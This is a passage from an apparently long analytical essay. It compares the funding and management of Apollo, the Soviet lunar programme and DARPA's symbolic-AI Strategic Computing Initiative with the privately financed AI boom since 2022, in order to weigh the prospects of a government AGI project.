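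Kennedy asked Webb whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority. Webb said it was one of several, because the agency also had to understand the space environment and many scientists doubted that a landing should come first. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy replied that everything NASA did should serve "getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians". He would gladly spread the rest over five or ten years. "I'm not that interested in space," he said, and the only reason to spend so much so quickly was to show that the United States had started behind and overtaken the Soviet Union. He noted that the government was spending seven million dollars on desalination and seven billion on space.

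The meeting is also evidence on whether money speeds up a crash programme. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human space flight, thought the extra $440 million would bring the scheduled landing forward from October to May 1967. Webb doubted that it would save much time. Robert Seamans, the agency's third-ranking official, agreed that NASA could schedule an earlier landing, but warned that a rushed programme that ran into trouble could take longer to fix than a steadier one. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn rocket. NASA planned for 3,900, and Webb expected better work from the smaller number.

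Dryden gave an example from Mercury, the programme that put the first Americans into space. NASA had scheduled it for 18 to 24 months, but it took 39, largely because of a structural fault in one rocket and a guidance failure in another.

Webb replied for NASA (1962) in a letter nine days later, and talk of extra money for an earlier landing ended. The first landing came in July 1969, about two years after either date on Holmes's charts. A fire had killed three astronauts during a launch-pad test in January 1967, and NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. No supplement to the 1963 budget would have prevented that. The dispute was over only an eighth of one year's budget, and Webb had political reasons for not wanting to go back to Congress, so it shows little about the effect of the money as a whole.

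Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, gives a rough idea of that larger effect. According to Dreier, Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, eight years after Kennedy's speech. Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, which NASA plans for 2028, eleven years after the programme began. Apollo's engineers moved faster even though they had to invent most of the technology. Dreier attributes this more to the early surge in funding, which let engineers work on the hard problems at once, than to the total. Artemis received about the same amount each year regardless of what it needed.

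### Half of NASA's budget

The Apollo funding in the table below comes from *Chariots for Apollo*. NASA's total spending comes from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, and the shares use the GDP series in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*. Fiscal years then ran from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Apollo ($ million) | All of NASA ($ million) | Apollo as share of GDP | NASA as share of GDP |
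|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 160 | 1,257 | 0.03% | 0.22% |
| 1963 | 617 | 2,552 | 0.10% | 0.43% |
| 1964 | 2,244 | 4,171 | 0.35% | 0.65% |
| 1965 | 2,615 | 5,092 | 0.38% | 0.74% |
| 1966 | 2,967 | 5,933 | 0.39% | 0.78% |
| 1967 | 2,916 | 5,425 | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| 1968 | 2,556 | 4,722 | 0.29% | 0.54% |
| 1969 | 2,025 | 4,251 | 0.21% | 0.45% |

Part of the jump in Apollo's funding between 1963 and 1964 is bookkeeping, because the Saturn V rocket and its engines are listed under Apollo only from 1964.

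Spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP if only Apollo is counted, and at 0.8% if all of NASA is. The Congressional Research Service counts Apollo alone, as do Levin and Maas in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, count all of NASA, which also built weather satellites, planetary probes and the two-man Gemini spacecraft. They state this, but they set their 0.8% beside 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, so a reader could conclude that Apollo was twice as large as the Manhattan Project. In today's economy, the difference between the two percentages is about $120 billion a year, so the choice of figure matters when people discuss AI spending "on the scale of Apollo".

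The lower figure is the right one for a single programme, though slightly too low. The Planetary Society puts Apollo's direct costs at $20.6 billion in the dollars of the time, plus $5.2 billion for buildings, salaries and overheads. The Manhattan Project's total includes its plants, so a fair comparison should include Apollo's buildings. Adding a quarter to the 1966 figure would raise the peak to 0.49% of GDP, but NASA had finished most of the construction by then, so the peak was probably between 0.4% and 0.5%.

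The same overheads explain most of the disagreement about Apollo's total cost. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion, and the Planetary Society gives an all-inclusive $25.8 billion. According to Dreier, NASA gave Congress a figure of $25.4 billion in 1973. All these totals fall within or just below the range of $20 billion to $40 billion that Webb had first given Congress. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, Webb had deliberately asked for plenty so that NASA could still finish if Congress later gave it less. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, overran its original estimate about fifteenfold.

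### One agency, many companies

NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. The number of people working for its contractors grew from 36,500 to 376,700 by 1965, when about nine in ten people on the programme worked for a company, university or research institute. Between 80% and 90% of NASA's budget went on contracts. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* attributes this partly to politics, since contracts won NASA political support in many states, and partly to speed, because the aerospace companies already had the engineers and factories.

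NASA kept the important decisions for itself, including the largest, which was how to get to the Moon. One plan was to land a whole spacecraft on the Moon and fly it home, which would have needed an enormous rocket. Another was to send up parts in several launches and assemble the spacecraft in Earth orbit. In mid-1962 NASA chose a third plan, in which the main ship would stay in orbit round the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down and brought them back. The lander did not have to carry the heat shield or the fuel for the trip home, so a single Saturn V could launch everything.

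That decision enlarged what Levin and Maas call the problem's surface area. Once engineers knew the route, NASA could specify each vehicle separately and have different companies build them at the same time. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V, North American also built the main ship, and Grumman built the lander. Holmes told Kennedy that he could not work out real schedules or costs until he knew what kind of mission NASA would fly.

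The contractors did not work at fixed prices. Each gave an estimate, NASA chose a winner, and the two then worked out what to build, which usually raised the cost. The aerospace industry had more engineers than work. McDonnell, which built Gemini, wanted to spend $25 million a month, and Webb held it to $16 million. NASA could limit the spending because it was the only customer. Kennedy had given Apollo the highest national priority in April 1962 (JFK Library, *James E. Webb's Career*), which gave the program first claim on scarce materials.

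Apollo therefore meets the definition of a single project, even though private companies did most of the work. The Air Force had its own plans for a winged spacecraft and a military space station, but the defence secretary cancelled the spacecraft in December 1963 and the Nixon administration cancelled the station in June 1969, before either had carried a crew.

### The Soviet lunar programme

When Kennedy announced his goal, the Soviet Union had no programme for landing people on the Moon. Its leaders approved one only in August 1964, more than three years later, and even then they divided the work between two competing design bureaus. Sergei Korolev's bureau, which had launched Sputnik and Gagarin, was to build a lander and a giant rocket, the N1. Vladimir Chelomei's was to send cosmonauts round the Moon without landing, using a different spacecraft and rocket.

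Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of large rocket engines. Glushko favoured propellants that ignite on contact and can be stored at room temperature. Korolev thought them too toxic for a crewed rocket and insisted on liquid oxygen, so he turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were small, so the N1's first stage needed thirty of them, while the Saturn V's first stage used five larger engines. The programme had no stand for testing the complete first stage on the ground, so engineers found its faults in flight.

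Korolev died in January 1966. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. The second failure, 17 days before the first American landing, wrecked the launch pad. In September 1968 Soviet engineers had sent an uncrewed ship carrying two tortoises round the Moon and back, but three Americans orbited the Moon that December. The Soviet government gave up the N1 in 1974 and for years denied that it had been racing.

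The American space programme was more centralised than the Soviet one because one agency controlled the money. The Soviet state owned every factory, but its programme was divided among several powerful bureaus, each with its own patrons in the party and the military, and nobody had Webb's authority over all of them.

For the first three years of Apollo, the Soviet Union had not entered the race to the Moon. Kennedy knew this was possible. In September 1963 he complained to Webb that it would help to know "whether they were going to the Moon and when". The following month the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said publicly that his country had no present plans for a crewed lunar flight, but Apollo continued. Roosevelt had likewise approved the bomb after the German effort failed, so in both of the largest American crash programmes the government overestimated its rival when it committed most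 of the money.

The United States landed people on the Moon first, and more than 57 years later no other country has done so. This is the longest lead of any case here, but it is very weak evidence of how hard Apollo was to copy, because the Soviet Union stopped trying. Soviet leaders had thought they could not do without an atomic bomb, and their country built one four years after the United States did. But landing second on the Moon would have gained them little, as Kennedy had pointed out to Webb in 1962.

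### Support faded before the landing

Apollo rarely had majority support among Americans. In May 1961, Gallup asked whether the country should spend $40 billion, or about $225 a person, to send a man to the Moon, and 58% said no while 33% said yes. Launius later compared polls from throughout the 1960s and found that 45% to 60% of Americans usually thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority considered Apollo worth its cost only around the time of the landing.

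Congress was more willing at first, and voted for the increases of 1961 and 1962 with little opposition. By 1963 that agreement was weakening. Eisenhower called a $40 billion race for national prestige "nuts", Republicans wanted the money for military space projects, and many scientists wanted it for other research. Kennedy asked for $5.7 billion for NASA that year, and the House committees were preparing to cut his request by more than a tenth.

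The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011), also by Logsdon, describes Kennedy and Webb discussing the problem that September. Kennedy feared an attack on the budget "unless the Russians did something dramatic", since the next American crewed flight was more than a year away. He complained that Apollo was "a hell of a lot of dough to go to the Moon" and wanted to give it a military justification, but Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, did not believe there was one. Two days after talking to Webb, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. Logsdon doubts that Kennedy wanted to abandon Apollo and thinks he was mainly worried about defending it in the 1964 election.

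Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 protected the programme from this argument. Apollo became a memorial to him, and Webb sometimes presented it that way when he asked Congress for money. Johnson, who had done as much as anyone to start Apollo, was now president.

NASA's spending peaked in fiscal 1966. By the end of fiscal 1969, three weeks before the landing, Apollo's annual funding had fallen by almost a third and NASA's spending by more than a quarter. Some of this decline was normal, because engineers spend the most while designing and testing a vehicle, before it flies. But that does not explain why so little new work replaced the design and testing work. In 1967 NASA asked for $455 million for further uses of Apollo's rockets and spacecraft, and Congress gave it $316 million.

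The Vietnam War was taking far more money than NASA. Annual military spending rose by $32 billion between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1968, an increase more than five times NASA's largest budget. The space race had also become less frightening. American astronauts flew ten Gemini missions between March 1965 and November 1966, while the Soviet Union launched no one. NASA's budget peaked in the middle of that period. It is hard to say how much of its later fall came from the war and how much from American success, but both made it harder to argue that the country must spend more to avoid falling behind.

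After the first Moon landing, Apollo's supporters had little left to argue for. NASA cancelled three later missions in 1970, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. The agency's next budget proposal stated that Apollo's objectives had been accomplished and that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

Apollo had broad political support for about two years. It survived after that because Webb had asked for enough money early on, had contractors in many states, and could appeal to Kennedy's memory. A programme whose difficult work came in its seventh or eighth year would have had to ask for its largest budgets when support was weakest. Support could fade in the same way for a government that pays for AGI because a rival seems to be ahead.

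### A Moon landing compared with AGI

Nobody can give a president a date for AGI comparable to von Braun's estimate for the moon landing. When Kennedy asked his experts whether the country would win, he got a usable answer within days, and von Braun's date of 1967 or 1968 was wrong by only a year or two. The physics was familiar, and the hard parts were engineering problems, such as handling liquid hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit, which Seamans thought NASA's engineers had underestimated by a factor of three.

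Everyone could also see when Apollo had succeeded. An estimated half a billion or more people watched the landing on television, and the Soviet government did not dispute it. Kennedy had picked the Moon because it was a contest with an obvious winner, and he told Webb that being ahead in science had done the country no good because nobody noticed. A president who wanted an equally obvious win in AI might not choose AGI. A narrower feat that the public could recognise, and that American laboratories were likely to achieve first, would serve better. But funding for AGI could last longer, because no single event would let Congress declare the job done.

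The commercial differences between Apollo and AI are larger. Only governments wanted to buy a trip to the Moon, so the money stopped when Congress lost interest. AI systems earn revenue from millions of customers, and investors can keep funding them whatever officials think of today's rival countries. A change of political mood is therefore less likely to cause a collapse in funding like the one after 1966, but governments also have less reason to pay in the first place.

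Apollo had no private competitor either. The companies that could have built a Moon rocket were short of work and eager for NASA's contracts, and none had a lunar programme of its own. Webb's main difficulty was keeping them from overspending the government's money. The leading AI companies, by contrast, already own the most capable models and raise their own capital, so a government that wanted to run a single AGI project would have to buy, direct or outbid companies that do not depend on it.

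## Military funding of symbolic AI, from the 1950s to 1993

The American armed forces began funding artificial intelligence in the 1950s, before the field had a name, and remained its most important patron for about thirty years. Their largest effort, the Strategic Computing Initiative, cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its backers hoped for machines that could see, understand speech and reason, but they got only some useful technology. When Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project and Kennedy approved Apollo, scientists could tell them roughly what the money would buy. Nobody could do that for AI, which also received far less money.

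### Reasoning with rules

Most of the AI money went to symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as statements and rules, and a computer combines them to reach conclusions. Suppose a program contains three rules:

1. If a vehicle has tracks and a gun turret, it is a tank.
2. If a tank is on the road to a bridge, the bridge is in danger.
3. If a bridge is in danger and a convoy plans to cross it, the convoy needs another route.

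A scout reports a vehicle with tracks and a turret on the road to a bridge that a convoy plans to cross. The report satisfies rule 1, so the program adds "this vehicle is a tank" to its list of facts. That fact satisfies rule 2, the result satisfies rule 3, and the program recommends another route, although no single rule connects tracks with convoys. The program can also work backwards, starting from the question of whether the convoy needs another route and looking for facts that would settle it.

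The method has two weaknesses. First, the program has no knowledge of tanks beyond these rules, so a tank under a tarpaulin matches none of them, and a person must first put what the scout saw into the words the rules use. Second, the number of possible chains grows very fast with their length. If ten rules apply at every step, there are a million chains of six steps and a trillion of twelve.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw dealt with the second weakness in Logic Theorist, a program they wrote in 1955 and 1956. It used rules of thumb to decide which steps were worth trying, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a classic work of mathematical logic. Simon told a class that over the Christmas break he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine", according to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*. (The Pentagon's research agency commissioned their history, then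 withdrew its support before they had finished. They never got full access to its records.)

Simon's boast was easier to believe then than it is now. People who can prove theorems can usually learn many other things, so a machine that proved theorems seemed to have the same general ability. Newell and Simon's next program, General Problem Solver, strengthened that impression. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a step that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. The method didn't depend on the subject, so the program seemed to need only more knowledge. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

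Students at MIT later wrote programs that solved algebra problems or moved coloured blocks around a table. Researchers expected the same methods to work on railway wagons and aircraft once computers had more memory and speed. But in the early 1970s theorists identified a large family of problems for which every known method takes exponentially longer as the problem grows, so faster hardware helps little.

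### Money with few questions

RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the Air Force, employed Newell and Shaw and provided the computer for Logic Theorist. The Air Force was also paying for a much larger project at MIT called SAGE, a network of computers that gathered data from radar stations and directed fighters towards Soviet bombers. SAGE wasn't AI, but several people who later ran AI funding had worked on it. Roland and Shiman quote the journalist Robert Buderi's judgement that it was the most expensive military research and development effort since the Manhattan Project. The armed forces would evidently spend heavily on computers if they faced a definite threat and had a job that engineers could specify.

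ARPA, the agency Eisenhower created after Sputnik, opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962. J. C. R. Licklider, its first director, was a psychologist who had worked on air defence at MIT and expected people and computers to think in close partnership. He had a handful of staff, could approve a proposal within weeks, and gave most of his budget to a few universities.

In 1963 ARPA gave MIT about $2 million for the first year of Project MAC. The project combined AI with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. Licklider helped a former colleague, Robert Fano, develop the proposal, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", left MIT for Stanford, where he founded a laboratory. Newell and Simon worked at what became Carnegie Mellon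 University. These three universities received most of ARPA's AI money and trained many of the next generation of AI researchers.

ARPA asked the researchers it funded for little in return. Newell recalled that researchers described their plans in general terms and, once the grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". This also suited ARPA, because the grants were small. Project MAC's first $2 million was about 0.0003% of US GDP.

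### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1966 the US government stopped funding machine translation, because programs that looked up words and rearranged the grammar could not handle meaning.

The Vietnam War then made Congress suspicious of military research. Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the 1970 defence appropriation that barred the Defense Department from basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the Mansfield Amendment the following year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 Congress renamed ARPA the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, as a reminder that its main customer was the military. Larry Roberts, who then ran IPTO, recalled that his staff had to do more paperwork and rewrite their AI submissions to stress possible impact rather than theory.

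Roberts had also started a five-year programme on speech understanding, on the advice of a group that Newell chaired. It cost about $15 million. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy could recognise sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but no system came close to processing speech as fast as a person talks. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, cancelled the planned follow-up programme.

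Heilmeier wanted every proposal to explain what was new, how to measure success and what milestones to expect. A delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions. He replied that this was irresponsible, and later said that they had wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Under him, IPTO's total budget stagnated while prices rose quickly, and its emphasis shifted away from basic research. Basic research received about 60% of IPTO's money in the early 1970s and 42% by fiscal 1980.

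But DARPA kept funding AI work with a demonstrable military use, and by 1982 IPTO's budget had recovered to $82 million.

### Japan announces a Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. Work began in 1982. The government spent about ¥54 billion on it, or under 0.002% of Japanese GDP a year. The engineers planned to run logical rules on many processors at once, so the project depended on both symbolic AI and parallel computing.

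Japanese companies had already taken markets for cars, televisions and memory chips from American ones, so the announcement alarmed people who might otherwise have ignored it. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who had heard Simon's boast as a student, published a book with Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan was about to dominate AI. Many computer scientists thought he was an alarmist, but Congress took the warning seriously. Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director that $50 million for a new computing programme was too little.

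Other countries responded as well:

- Britain began the Alvey Programme in 1983, with about £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry over five years. The public money came to about 0.01% of British GDP a year, several times the American share, though it covered chips and software engineering as well as AI.
- The European Community started ESPRIT in 1984, a research programme in information technology that cost about 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) in its first phase. Companies and other participants paid half.
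- American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which invested $300 million in shared research over eight years. Congress relaxed antitrust law to help such ventures.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who then ran IPTO, were among the officials who visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted that he had still presented Japan as the arch-enemy when asking Congress for money, and had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members. Roosevelt and Kennedy had overestimated their rivals because they lacked good information, but in this case the officials with the best information exaggerated the threat because it helped them seek funding.

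They were right about the Fifth Generation project, which ended in 1992. It strengthened Japanese computer research but produced no machines that overtook American ones.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Kahn, who had helped to design the protocols behind the internet, believed that microchips, computers with many processors, and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed spending $648 million to $730 million on them over six years. He expected useful applications to follow but would not say which ones or when.

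Cooper did not think he could sell that to Congress. He had directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and wanted specific products, with dates and measurable milestones. Kahn objected that this was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Roland and Shiman agree that the Apollo model was a poor fit, because Apollo's engineers had applied largely known capabilities to a new problem. In Levin and Maas's terms, machine intelligence was not on the runway, as Apollo had been.

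Cooper prevailed, at least in the written plan of October 1983. It set out a pyramid with shared equipment at the bottom, followed by microchips, new computer designs, AI and, near the top, three military applications. Each layer was supposed to supply the one above it. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in the first year and eventually about $150 million a year. Congress approved the programme that December.

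The plan depended on expert systems, programs that used rules collected from human specialists and were then the most successful branch of symbolic AI. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure its computers and, by the company's estimate, saved it $40 million a year. Existing systems contained about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems that contained 30,000 rules and applied 12,000 a second.

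The 475 rules in MYCIN, a well-known medical system of the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to write. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA therefore hoped for a general-purpose shell that developers could fill with knowledge of any subject, and paid two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one.

Robert Everett and Frederick Brooks, who sat on a Pentagon advisory panel, doubted that AI was ready. Everett had worked on SAGE, and Brooks had led software development for IBM's most important computer line. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could yet solve. Other computer scientists objected to what they called killer robots. Most of the field took the money anyway. At a 1985 conference, one participant said the programme was "already a success. We've got the money."

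### A truck, a co-pilot and an admiral's adviser

*Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists one application for each of the main services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. The applications were mainly a way to win support. Kahn had first suggested an underwater vehicle, but the Navy was already researching those in secret, so DARPA offered the Army a land vehicle instead.

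The planners wanted the Autonomous Land Vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. Clint Kelly, who organised the work, asked vision researchers for a realistic schedule and made their figures about 20% more ambitious. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, received a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle near Denver.

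The eight-ton vehicle could follow a road on some days. It had trouble with shadows, asphalt patches, dirt on the tarmac and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles. A new swivelling camera mount made it veer from side to side until it left the road. With public demonstrations to prepare for, the engineers concentrated on passing the next test. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes their account of an obstacle-avoidance program so specialised that its developers could not test it in a car park. The vehicle's best-known cross-country run, in 1987, covered about 600 metres at roughly 3 kilometres an hour.

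The Pilot's Associate came closer to working. It combined five expert systems to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Both companies were willing to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter.

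In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasion and released flares. It needed three hours to process 30 minutes of flying, though its developers expected faster computers to close that gap. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, and the Air Force began preparing the system for combat conditions. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would never enter service. Good Science Project credits the work with useful lessons about making several expert systems cooperate, and some of those lessons were used in later systems.

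The Navy got the most practical use from its software. Developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, supplied it with the same data headquarters received, and let experienced officers criticise each version. The programs tracked which ships were ready, compared American forces with hostile ones and helped to plan operations. The tasks were narrow, the information already came in words and numbers, and the users could say what they needed. The land vehicle had none of these advantages, because it had to turn a camera image into facts before it could apply any rules.

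People disagree about how much of this was AI. The Navy's shipboard system started from an earlier program that Newell's group had developed for an aircraft carrier. When a colleague asked, Newell said the earlier program contained no AI.

### How the programme ended

Nobody built the general-purpose shell. Teknowledge delivered its version late and with important parts missing. IntelliCorp's researchers each solved part of the problem, but their solutions did not fit together. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had expected this. He had written that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow subjects and showed no general principle of intelligence. He told both companies not to expect further support when their contracts ran out.

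Politics had already weakened the programme. Cooper and Kahn both left in 1985 after a long struggle over who was in charge, and a deficit-reduction law passed that year squeezed DARPA's budget. DARPA wound the programme down gradually. It kept the part that was working, computers with many processors, and moved its effort into a federal high-performance computing programme. "Grand challenges" in science replaced machine intelligence as the goal.

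Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's managers failed to connect the parts of the program. *ARPA and SCI* puts more weight on the technology and argues that better management could not have saved the AI. This explanation fits the evidence better. Processors sped up roughly as the planners had hoped, and then far more, but expert systems could not turn the extra speed into broader ability. Rule-based vision also disappointed people outside DARPA, which the managers' quarrels cannot explain.

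More money for writing rules would probably not have helped much either. Doug Lenat began the Cyc project at MCC in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Over decades, he and his colleagues entered millions of statements without producing anything close to general intelligence.

Speech recognition was the main exception. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words at the speed of normal speech with more than 90% accuracy, and by the end of the programme researchers had passed DARPA's original target of 10,000 words. They did this by relying less on hand-written rules and more on probabilities. Their programs used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to represent a given part of a word, and text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another. Today's language models also predict the next word, but with neural networks.

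### Well under a hundredth of Apollo

Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, or 0.0023% of US GDP in 1985. Apollo's peak share of GDP was about 170 times as large. To match that share in 1985, DARPA would have needed roughly $17 billion a year, more than the Pentagon's entire research and development budget of $15.3 billion in 1981. The table uses budget figures from Roland and Shiman for everything except Apollo.

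| Spending | Amount a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1966 | $2,967 million | 0.39% |
| All of DARPA, 1981 | $576 million | 0.018% |
| IPTO, 1982 | $82 million | 0.0025% |
| Strategic Computing, average | $100 million | 0.0023% |
| IPTO's AI programmes after the increase | $44 million | 0.001% |

Strategic Computing was only partly an AI programme. In its first year, 13% of the money went to AI, 15% to the applications, and the rest to chips, computers and shared equipment. Even Kahn's original proposal, with its peak of $225 million in 1988, would have reached only about a ninetieth of Apollo's share. Reagan's missile-defence programme, which began at almost the same time, started with $2 billion.

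DARPA split the work among many organizations instead of gathering it in a single project. In the first year it signed 39 research contracts, 16 with companies, 15 with universities and 8 with government or private laboratories. Kahn and Cooper wanted the parts to fit together, but no single laboratory was responsible for building the combined system, and nobody in any country completed one.

This history can be read as proof that armed forces will pay for AI on promise alone, since they did so on and off for nearly four decades. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) found a similar habit in more recent documents. It draws on a search of 7,187 Defense Department files inviting research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and on a close examination of three long-running funding programmes. Officials repeatedly reported progress, named a remaining problem, and used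 it to justify more research. The paper illustrates this pattern but does not measure how common it was.

Funding depended on results as well as promise. Officials stopped funding machine translation in 1966, speech research in the mid-1970s and general-purpose expert systems after 1987, each time because the results had disappointed them. IPTO's successes in time-sharing, computer graphics and the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) gave its directors a reputation that helped them keep funding AI when AI had produced less.

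The low sums also explain much of the military's patience with symbolic AI. A military agency can support a doubtful idea for decades if it costs a few hundred-thousandths of GDP, and the decision never has to reach the president. This history is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would spend several hundred times as much.

Loosemore and Goertzel could fairly reply that their prediction was never tested, because DARPA never had a prototype close to human-level AI. The Fifth Generation was a rival's plan, with no machine behind it. Even so, it led to new programmes in the United States and Europe within three years. This suggests that the fear of falling behind spreads easily, though it didn't bring in very much money.

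### Neural networks, mostly on other budgets

DARPA's main AI programmes also backed an approach that did not lead to today's most capable systems, which are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers show the network examples, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce its errors.

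Neural networks are as old as symbolic AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of artificial neurons in 1943, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns. The Office of Naval Research paid for his work. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published a book on what simple perceptrons could not do, and interest in neural networks fell sharply. Minsky led one of the laboratories that ARPA supported most generously, so the leading critics of neural networks were much better funded than the people who still worked on them.

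The revival of neural networks in the 1980s had several sources of funding. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in a multilayer network contributed to an error. They had support from the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a charity funded by the sale of a company that had once written software for the SAGE air-defence system. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped support him there. AT&T's Bell Laboratories employed Yann LeCun, who trained networks to read handwritten digits.

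The military also funded neural networks. The Navy paid for some of the most important work, and DARPA took a brief interest in the late 1980s. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a small network to steer a van that the university had developed with Strategic Computing money. But these grants were small compared with what the symbolic laboratories had received since 1963.

DARPA probably would not have done much better, at least in the short run, by putting its $1 billion into neural networks. Hinton has since said that the computers of the time were thousands of times too slow and the datasets thousands of times too small, a point that *ARPA and SCI* repeats. Researchers also set up the networks with technical faults that more funding might have exposed sooner. Even a crash programme that chose the right method in 1983 might have had to wait about twenty-five years for the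 hardware.

### Did the by-products repay the money?

The best-known defence of the spending is based on DART, a logistics program the American military used to plan the movement of troops and supplies around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that DART repaid all of the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. Roland and Shiman claim only that it saved more than Strategic Computing had cost.

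The claim is plausible, mainly because wars are so expensive. Moving half a million people and their equipment to the Gulf cost billions of dollars, so a small improvement in planning could save enough to cover decades of research grants. But Reis had an obvious interest in the answer, and any estimate of the saving depends on a guess about what planners would have done without the program. The claim is better evidence that DARPA had spent little than that anyone was close to machine intelligence.

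Some of the other by-products are easier to verify. DARPA paid for MOSIS, a service that combined chip designs from many students and researchers into one production run. A designer could send in a file and receive a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS began in 1979, before Strategic Computing, but grew with its support and handled 1,880 projects in 1989. Strategic Computing also paid for several early computers with many processors, and showed that such machines could be built, programmed and sold. Its failed land vehicle was a precursor to the driverless-car races that DARPA organised in the 2000s, which helped start the present industry.

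Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was funding AI, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had put that money into networking instead. According to *ARPA and SCI*, however, DARPA's networking manager kept his work out of Strategic Computing because he didn't need the money and feared the political attention.

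Modern AI may owe more to DARPA's spending on chips than to its spending on expert systems. Designers used MOSIS to make early graphics processors, and companies now train neural networks on descendants of those chips, which have thousands of processing units working in parallel. Kahn was right that faster chips and parallel computers would make better AI possible, but he expected them to run rule-based programs.

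## The AI boom since 2022, paid for by companies

The largest American technology companies expect to spend about $777 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. That is about 2.4% of US GDP, or six times Apollo's share at its peak, and nearly all of the money is private. Spending grew fastest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the boom is the first real test of the claim that a convincing demonstration brings in money.

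### From scaling results to ChatGPT

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models' average error in predicting text fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, as long as the model and its data grew too. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A company could now estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying for it, but couldn't tell from the formula which new abilities the model would have.

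Little money followed at first. The computing to train GPT-3, which OpenAI announced later that year, cost an estimated $12 million. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* points out that this was less than the price of one F-35 fighter's missiles and its pilot's helmet. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but spread it over several years.

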